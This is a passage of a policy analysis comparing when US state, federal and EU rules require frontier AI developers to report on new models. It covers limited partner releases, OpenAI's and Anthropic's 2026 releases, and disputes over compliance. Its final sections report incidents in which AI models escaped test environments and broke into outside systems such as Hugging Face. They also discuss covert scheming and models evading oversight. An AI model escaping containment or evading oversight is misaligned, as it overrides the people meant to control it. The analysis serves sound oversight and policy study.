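| RAISE, as introduced in 2025 | Yes | What is "reasonably necessary" for development, evaluation or legal compliance | Day 60 |
| SB 53 | No | "Primary purpose" of developing or evaluating | Day 120 |
| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | No | The same as SB 53 | Day 120 |

SB 1047 didn't use the word "deploy" for its trigger, but the events it covered are close enough to compare.

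New York's change had both a benefit and a drawback for the public. The 2025 bill would have produced an earlier document, but that document was a general protocol, and the developer would have kept the test results. The amended law requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results for the particular model, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to use it. The amendment dropped public disclosure tied to the start of staff use, a period New York now handles through confidential summaries, as California does.

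Matching definitions also let a company write one report for both states and publish it on the same day. CSIS found that the strictest American proposals had failed while more modest ones, closer to what companies already did, became law. The change in New York's trigger fits that pattern. Morrison Foerster lists three effects of the amendment: a revenue threshold for large developers, lower penalties and a later start to enforcement. It doesn't list the definition of "deploy", which makes a 60-day difference for M.

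New York kept one trigger that doesn't depend on release. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. If M's developer trains M in New York, the developer needs the statement from day 0. But the statement only identifies the company, its larger owners, its offices and three people to contact, so an official couldn't use it to judge how dangerous M might be. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

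The penalties for missing a transparency report are higher. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's penalty clause for publication failures covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company must publish the basic report but faces no fine under that clause. Enforcement in New York starts in January 2027, so California's was the only one of the three state laws that carried a penalty for a model released in 2026.

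### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing to 6 July, while another law firm, Latham & Watkins, dates it to 7 July. Both firms describe the act as drawing heavily on the California and New York laws.

The reporting duty has the same two starting points. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a bill tracker's summary of the text sent to the governor, refers to transparency reports "before deploying new or substantially modified frontier models". If Illinois uses "deploy" as California does, which is likely given the bill's origins, M's report would be due there by day 120 as well.

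The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that large developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. Penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. California legislators added a requirement for outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final bill, and New York legislators took one out of the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. An audit could help with the weakest part of the definition of "deploy", because an auditor who can read a developer's contracts could ask why it treated a beta with 200 companies as testing. But auditors may not look at that question, since developers will probably ask them to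 concentrate on whether the developer followed its framework.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The most prominent complaint under SB 53 so far concerns the content of OpenAI's reports, not their timing. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, names three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

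The allegation is based on the framework that OpenAI published in May, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes risk tiers numbered one to three. None of the system cards for the three releases gave a tier in any category. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so the Midas Project argues that leaving out the tiers was a violation. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that a company then had to follow them.

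OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its approach was based on its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy, and that the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older policy, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. The Midas Project objected that the older policy doesn't assess loss of control. That omission stood out because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

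The framework's wording is looser than the allegation suggests, so a missing tier number is not clearly a breach. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" and sets out no numbered tiers for manipulation.

The transparency report requirement is harder for OpenAI to meet. In its framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of those assessments, including the results, by the time it deploys a model, so readers should be able to find them in the system cards.

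OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and reports on whether the model reasons about how graders will judge it. OpenAI could argue that this is its loss-of-control assessment under another name, since the law doesn't require particular headings. But it does require a summary of assessments made under the framework, and a reader who has to work out which section covers which part of the framework hasn't really been given one. The Midas Project's case is stronger if it rests on the missing summaries rather than the missing tiers.

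The Midas Project counts the GPT-5.6 preview as a release that needed its own report, and OpenAI published a system card for it. In its quoted replies, OpenAI doesn't rely on the word "preview" the way Google relied on "experimental" a year earlier. If outsiders could use the model for their own work, SB 53 supports the Midas Project's view that the preview counted as a release.

The count of three violations is less certain. If the July version of GPT-5.6 was neither a new model nor a substantial modification of the preview, it needed no second transparency report, so an inadequate one might not be a separate violation. OpenAI could still have broken its framework twice. At up to $1 million per violation, the difference would hardly matter to OpenAI, but any developer that moves from a preview to a finished product would face the same question.

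OpenAI published the Astra card at launch on 3 September and revised it six days later. The revision expanded on the limits of the alignment tests and warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Users who read the card before the revision saw a less cautious account. SB 53 requires a report by launch but has no specific rule for correcting it afterwards. A strict deadline may make such corrections more common.

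The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the group's account, argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model couldn't do, but conceded that its policy was "ambiguous" on the point. In that case, too, the company had published a safety report with the model, and the dispute was over whether it had followed its own rules.

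### The official response

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, doesn't appear to have ruled publicly on the Midas Project's claims. On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the claims appeared in Fortune, he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), ties the subpoena to incidents involving the company's models and says his department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

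Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November over the safety of its testing. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to the Midas Project's argument, but the suit is not an official endorsement of the claim about missing tiers.

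*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted something like this. It argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI's framework and system cards were both public. If a developer quietly classed a beta as testing, an employee might report it, but an outside group couldn't make the same comparison without published documents about the beta.

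### Who could clarify "deploy"

SB 53 requires a yearly review of three of its definitions, but "deploy" isn't one of them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department asked for public comments on those three terms before 1 June 2026.

The legislature evidently expected the size of frontier models to change faster than the ways of releasing them. But the department has to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or company is covered, and whether a company can tell in advance. Outsiders would have trouble verifying "primary purpose", whereas an auditor can at least check whether a model meets a compute threshold.

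The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the most detailed guide to putting the law into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), on 10 November 2026. It describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies ways to check it. The summary gives three examples of early choices for California: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. It doesn't mention the boundary between testing and deployment.

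The study predicts that many governments will want confidence that models have undergone suitable safety tests before they allow companies to deploy them. That would go further than SB 53, which requires companies to report but not to get permission. The study also recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It calls for a stronger evaluation system, which could make the summaries in transparency reports easier to check.

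California's legislature could amend the definition of "deploy", and a court could interpret it if the Attorney General sued over a missing report. New York may clarify the term first. Its amended act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. The office could, for example, require developers to file a short notice whenever they rely on the testing exception, stating the number of outside users and the terms of their access. Because the two states use the same words, such a rule would probably influence how companies read California's law too.

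## 2026: releases limited to selected partners

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act has a separate category for models released only to selected companies. In 2026 the leading American developers began releasing their strongest models this way, starting with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. Two months later the White House issued an executive order that sets timing by the number of days before partners get access, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 limited to selected partners at the government's request.

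### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. This was the company's first such review, according to its *System Card* (2026).

On 7 April, six weeks later, the company announced a programme for defending important software against attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and adds that more than 40 other organisations had access. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Partners could, for example, search their own and open-source code for vulnerabilities or attack their own systems to find weak points.

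Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

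Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking. It could find unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them, often with no human help. It found one flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic feared that wide access would speed up attacks as well as repairs. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, didn't require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card.

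Anthropic published a full system card for a model that it didn't plan to make generally available, a first for the company at least. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called the model the first since GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. That isn't quite right, since OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2 straight away and DeepMind announced Gopher without opening it to outsiders.

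The card came out on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and runs to more than 240 pages. It includes tests of ordinary conversation, which had little relevance to partners scanning code. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions, and technical details of some flaws that software maintainers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. It promised to report publicly on the programme's results within 90 days, by 6 July.

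The system card is inconsistent about whether giving partners access to the model was a release. One passage describes Anthropic's decision to "release the model to a small number of partners", and a footnote two pages later reads "the model has not been released". Both sentences make sense in context, but a reporting duty that begins at "release" would start on 7 April under the first and not at all under the second.

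### Whether the partners were using or evaluating the model

The Glasswing partners mostly tested their own software rather than the model. A bank that runs Mythos Preview on its payment system, for example, learns where that system is weak. SB 53 excludes access from its definition of deployment only if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and looking for flaws in other code doesn't meet that condition by itself.

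Anthropic could make some case that the release was for evaluation. It described the programme as a research preview, asked partners to share what they learned and planned to use the card's findings in later releases. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) also described Glasswing as a way for key organisations to test the model before more people got it.

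The evidence that partners were using the model is stronger than the evidence that they were testing it. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and every repaired flaw helped do that whether or not the company learned anything about its model. It would surely have given the same access even if it had expected to learn nothing. It also set a price for continued use. Its system card covers outside testers in a separate section. These testers, who included government organisations, examined the model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. By June, Anthropic wrote that partners had been "deploying the model".

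If the access counted as use, the system card may have been late. SB 53 requires the report by the time of deployment, but many partners had already been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks" by 7 April. (This assumes that the model passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, which outsiders can't confirm.) Anthropic could answer that those weeks were a trial and that real use began with the announcement. This is plausible, because it presented the partners' early experience as findings about the model. But a partner could move from trial to use with the same account, model and task, and nobody outside the programme could tell when that happened.

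Commercial early access raises the same problem. The payments company Stripe tested Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, before Anthropic launched it in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in one day the model made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. If Stripe kept the change, it also got substantial work out of the test. SB 53 probably still exempts the test, though SB 1047's stricter wording might not have.

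The developer of Model M might call the first three weeks of partner access a trial. The transparency report would then be due on day 141 instead of day 120, even though all 40 firms had the model throughout.

### Whether Mythos reached the European market

In Europe, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the Union market if it supplied the model for use there as part of its business. All 11 launch partners are American, but several employ engineers in Europe, and the European Commission's guidelines count API access as placing a model on the market, without setting a minimum number of customers. Anthropic therefore probably met the test if, for example, one of those engineers used the model in Dublin in April to check her employer's code, but probably did not if the contracts ruled out use in the Union.

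Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have settled this publicly. The system card names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, but that doesn't show that anyone in Europe had access to this particular model.

In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS asked whether the EU had any authority over the model and suggested that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market. That seems generous to Anthropic, because the exclusion ends once a developer supplies a model for use, and the partners were using it to secure software that people depended on. The argument is stronger for partners who only reported on how well the model performed.

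Anthropic's own use of the model might also count as placing it on the market. The Decoder pointed to the Commission's example of internal use that is essential to a product or service in the EU. In its risk report, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "used heavily" inside the company for coding and generating data. If that work was essential to the services Anthropic sells in Europe, the model could have been on the market before any partner had it. It would be hard to prove that the work was essential, because Anthropic had run those services well with earlier models.

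EU officials mostly talked about access. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli confirmed that her office had not yet obtained Mythos through its talks with Anthropic. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli hoped Anthropic would follow the Code of Practice "if and when" it released the model to the general public. The legal test doesn't require release to the general public, so her remark doesn't settle the status of the partner programme. Tech Policy Press argued that the AI Office had some ways to oversee such a model even before its developer deployed it on the EU market.

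Anthropic agreed around the end of May to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. The United States then imposed export controls, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA had access to the successor model, Mythos 5, by 10 September, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

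TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that it was unclear what "access" meant for ENISA, and that neither side had said which configuration the agency was testing. If ENISA examines what the model can do, it has testing access, which alone probably doesn't place a model on the market. If it uses the model to search for vulnerabilities in EU institutions' networks, its position is much like that of any other Glasswing partner, even if it pays nothing.

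By September, though, the question mattered little in practice for Mythos 5. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Under the Commission's guidelines, the first supply of Fable 5 to a European customer would therefore have placed Mythos 5 on the market too. The uncertainty remains for Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart.

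### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified method for measuring models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

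Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The order sets no compute threshold, so M's developer would have to ask whether M was covered. Outsiders couldn't work out the answer because the benchmarks are secret.

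Published summaries disagree on when the government gets access. Fortune (2026) described it as up to 30 days "before broader release", which most readers would take to mean release to the public. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a "pre-release review window", which could refer to release to the public or to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, places the access before release to other trusted partners.

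BGR is right. The clause in the Federal Register gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The clause doesn't mention the public. The word "other" also suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner.

For M, the two readings differ by 30 days:

| Reading | Earliest government access | Head start on partners | Head start on the public |
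|---|---|---|---|
| Before release to trusted partners (the order's text) | Day 90 | 30 days | 60 days |
| Before public release (the looser summaries) | Day 120 | None | 30 days |

On the looser reading, officials would first see M on the day 40 companies started using it. Under the actual text, they could find a problem while the developer still had time to choose different partners or postpone the programme. They could also pass on findings in time for the transparency report due in California on day 120, although the order doesn't ask them to.

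A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR, and some people in the industry wanted 14. For M, 90 days would have meant access from day 30, a month before the developer's own staff began using the model, and 14 days would have meant access from day 106.

The clause's "up to" sets a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a single day. If a company goes straight from testing to a public launch, there is no partner release to count back from. The outside testers who get M on day 90 might also count as trusted partners, which would move the government's earliest date to day 60. That reading is less natural, because the order describes trusted partners as receiving early access to promote innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the 40 firms fit that description better than a red team does.

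The order also produces no public document. It arranges access to the model but doesn't call for a safety report, and it promises developers confidentiality.

The agencies finalised the framework in August but didn't publish it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about it. The order outlines the framework, but the public can't tell whether the final version keeps the 30 days, how it defines release, or what happens if officials find a serious problem. A company can compare the framework with its duties in California or Europe only if the government shares the terms with it.

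### The June withdrawal

Under Section 3, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to force Anthropic's newest models off the market.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June it received a directive that barred every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the directive's legal basis was national security export controls.

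The government's letter didn't explain the concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute, since the government published no technical case with the directive for outsiders to compare.

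Anthropic worked with the American government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this early access didn't prevent a recall three days after release. The 30 days in the executive order might have helped by giving officials more time, but people can find new ways around the safeguards at any point after release.

Export controls also have a different trigger from any of the reporting rules. They apply when a foreign national gets access to controlled technology, even in an office in San Francisco. A similar directive could therefore apply to M from day 60 if any of the staff using the model were foreign nationals, whether or not any partner or member of the public had it.

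The ban didn't violate the executive order. The order's promise about licensing covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. A developer that cooperates under the voluntary framework could still face a compulsory order later.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models or give foreigners in the United States access to them. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the company had first added more safeguards. Anthropic planned to restore access on 1 July.

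California's SB 53 may not have required a new report when the models returned. It requires one when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a model. Many of Fable 5's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering. A developer can tighten these classifiers without changing the main model. Users would notice the difference, and it may be the most important safety change, but the law's wording doesn't clearly cover it.

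### GPT-5.6, from 20 partners to the public

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, according to Quartz (2026). About 20 partners would get the models first, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Information reported that Altman considered this the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible.

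The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI published a system card the same day, so the public could read about the models before they could use them. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports, for example, that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI also disclosed the government's request and promised an updated card when the models became generally available.

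Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the wider release 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has the same date. Its introduction repeats much of the June text but omits the paragraph about the limited preview, so a reader who finds only the July card might not learn from the introduction that selected companies had the models first.

OpenAI continued testing during the preview and worked closely with its partners, so it could have tried to classify those 13 days as evaluation and published nothing until July. Instead, it published the card at the start, which avoided any argument about the partners' primary purpose. The timing was good even if the Midas Project is right that the card left out information that SB 53 requires.

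The sequence only partly matches the executive order, whose framework didn't yet exist. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the partners got access. But Quartz reported that officials wanted to test new models before a wider release, and the 13 days between the partner and public releases gave them time to do so. In practice, the government treated public release as an important deadline too. This may be partly why the looser summaries of the order seem natural, although they get the text wrong.

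OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that it was free to refuse the request, although it described its own case as voluntary. It agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept its two-part arrangement for later models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as the same underlying model and refers readers to a joint system card. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in dangerous areas.

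For Mythos Preview, limited release was a stage that might come before a wider release, but for the 5.2 pair it is permanent and runs alongside general availability. Under a rule based on the stage a model has reached, both "limited release" and "general availability" would be correct for the 5.2 model.

One report is probably enough in law. SB 53 attaches the duty to a frontier model, and the European guidelines look at the pre-training run. Removing a filter changes neither. But a single report has to describe two quite different sets of risks:

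| Subject | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The general public | Vetted security teams and life scientists |
| Main protection against misuse | Safeguards that block or limit dangerous work | Vetting and monitoring |
| Capabilities that matter most | What users can still do with the safeguards on | What the model can do in cybersecurity and biology without them |
| Most useful tests | Attempts to get around the safeguards | Checks on who gets access, and whether monitoring catches misuse |

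Some findings apply to both the restricted and public versions of a model. In the joint card for the previous pair, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The hacking and biology filters on Fable, the public version, wouldn't fix that, so Fable's users need to know about it too.

Capability scores need more careful reporting. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score, 76.3%, which indicates the danger if someone gets past Fable's safeguards, not what an ordinary user can do. A report that gave only one model's score for hacking would mislead either the public or the regulator.

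The safety report may also have to cover a second model. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a sensitive request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but those were the sessions most relevant to safety. Anyone judging how Fable 5 handled questions about viruses needed the test results for Opus 4.8 too.

There are already more than two configurations. At the launch of Mythos 5, Anthropic planned a version for biologists with the biology safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place, while its security partners had the reverse. In October 2026 it introduced three tiers of access for security teams, which also apply to cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Monitoring also varies. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, but some security customers with existing agreements that it would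 keep no data could retain those agreements for Mythos 5.2. A system card that describes 30-day monitoring as a safeguard should include the number of customers not covered by it.

Timing the report is harder if partners and the public get different versions on different dates. Suppose the 40 partners get M without cyber safeguards on day 120, and the public gets it with them on day 150. SB 53 probably requires only the report due on day 120. If that report covers only the partners' version, the public has no account of the safeguards it relies on. A report covering both versions would have to describe safeguards that the developer may still be building. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 by publishing a system card when partners got access and an updated one when the public did, but the second card was largely voluntary.

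## 2026: incidents before release and proposals for an earlier trigger

In a limited release, at least some outsiders can see what a model does. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing in-house escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

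Researchers had argued since 2025 that reporting should start before release. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models in training and testing, and by early December members of Congress had proposed three competing bills. Under one, government staff would test a model before the developer's employees could use it in their work.

### The case for reporting on internal use

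*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which the testing company Apollo Research published in April 2025, argues that AI companies will use their most advanced models internally first and may never release some of them. A company that can automate its researchers' work will pull further ahead of its rivals, so it has a reason to keep its best model to itself. If companies act on that incentive, a rule triggered by release will cover less and less of the most important work.

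The study focuses on two dangers. A company might unknowingly let a model that covertly pursues its own goals help design later models, giving that model access to more of the company's systems and computing power. A company might also gain economic and political power through private progress before anyone outside notices. In both cases the harm builds up while the public has no access to the models, so a report due at launch would come late or never.

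In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, based heavily on predictions by company leaders. The study acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how the companies used their own models. Part of the forecast later came true with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used heavily without a public release. However, Anthropic withheld the model because it feared hacking, not for competitive reasons.

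Apollo's researchers also looked at other dangerous industries, including those that handle biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. Before a substance is sold, rules in these industries commonly require risk assessments and restrict who may use it. Kwon and Casper make a similar comparison with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which submit their trial plans before testing. The comparison with chemicals is limited because a developer can change a model every week, while a chemical stays the same during its assessment.

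The study recommends that companies prepare a system card before using a model internally, which for Model M means before day 60. The company would share the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, not the public. The study also recommends tests for covert scheming before staff use the model, limits on which employees get access, an internal board to oversee these decisions, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. These recommendations are for companies, and the researchers left open whether lawmakers should impose them.

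Kwon and Casper asked in January 2026 whether the new laws would reach this kind of use. They found three gaps:

- **Scope.** Some rules cover only external release, and others mention internal use without defining the key terms. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, directs evaluators to look for models that escape human control, but it has no means of enforcement against a model that stays inside the company.
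- **Timing.** The laws assume a finished version that someone can assess. Companies connect internal models to their code, their training runs and other models, and keep changing those connections, so even the boundaries of the system are hard to draw.
- **Information.** A released model produces complaints, press coverage and independent tests. An internal one produces nothing that outsiders can see. The federal bill would let regulators demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

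Officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists, which is the best argument for a duty to report rather than a power to investigate.

### What California and New York require on internal use

Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish the main report until an outsider gets a model for real use, but the law imposes other duties earlier. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also review those risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. As Kwon and Casper point out, the law doesn't define "extensively", so M's developer could treat the first weeks after day 60 as light use and postpone the review.

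Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act also requires quarterly summaries. Officials can use its register of developers to see which companies to watch, but the register doesn't list the companies' internal models.

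Quarterly filing can be slow. Suppose the developer's staff start using M the day after a filing. The next summary is due about three months later, around day 150. By then the 40 partner firms have had M for a month. Their access required the developer to publish a transparency report, so the confidential early warning would arrive after the public report. If the filing date fell on day 61 instead, the state would learn of internal use two months before any partner had access.

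A summary may also contain little information. Developers send their conclusions without the underlying test data, and neither California nor New York has an independent way to check them. California protects certain employees who report problems, which gives officials another source of information. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

The duty to report incidents is broader in that it also covers smaller frontier developers. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Neither deadline depends on whether the model has been released. California's reporting system includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so its legislators clearly expected some incidents to happen before launch.

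### The incidents of July to September 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's two models reached the open internet from a closed test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. She adds that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had been involved in a months-long breakout before the hack. If so, the breakout probably spanned at least one quarterly filing date.

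Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases within days. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic faulted its models for discounting evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests, according to the Indian Express.

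In 2025, Apollo's researchers worried mainly about models at work inside a company, but the models in these incidents were being tested. Most reporting rules exempt testing, on the reasonable assumption that a model under evaluation affects only its evaluators. That assumption no longer holds when the test environment fails. A rule that started from internal deployment, on day 60 for M, could also have missed these incidents if the company was still only evaluating the model.

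The model's stage of release isn't a good guide to the danger either, because a model that already has a published system card and customers can still break out of a later test. One of Anthropic's cases involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to its security partners in June, before it disclosed the incident.

Outsiders can't tell how common such incidents are. Several companies disclosed incidents soon after OpenAI did. They may have searched their records after reading about the hack, or they may have already known and no longer wanted to stay silent. A reporting duty would have helped officials tell which explanation was right. It would not necessarily have helped Hugging Face, since reports under SB 53 go to the state, not to the company a model attacked.

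### Why OpenAI did not have to report

Under California's law, OpenAI owed no transparency report because the models hadn't been released. But the law's incident rules apply to released and unreleased models alike, so the models' unreleased status doesn't explain the missing incident report, although Constantin's article gives the impression that the law failed for that reason.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials found the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Loss of control is one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, but it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

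The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July, has nearly the same list but drops the injury requirement from two of the four items.

| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights | Only if death or injury results | Always |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | If harm results | If harm results |
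| The developer loses control of the model | Only if death or injury results | Always |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls | Only outside tests designed to provoke this, and if it shows a much greater catastrophic risk | The same |

In this case, OpenAI's duty to report a loss of control depended on whether anyone was hurt, regardless of whether the models had been released. If the unreleased models had caused an injury, OpenAI would have had 15 days to file a report. It wouldn't have had to report a loss of control if a fully released model had broken into Hugging Face and nobody had been hurt.

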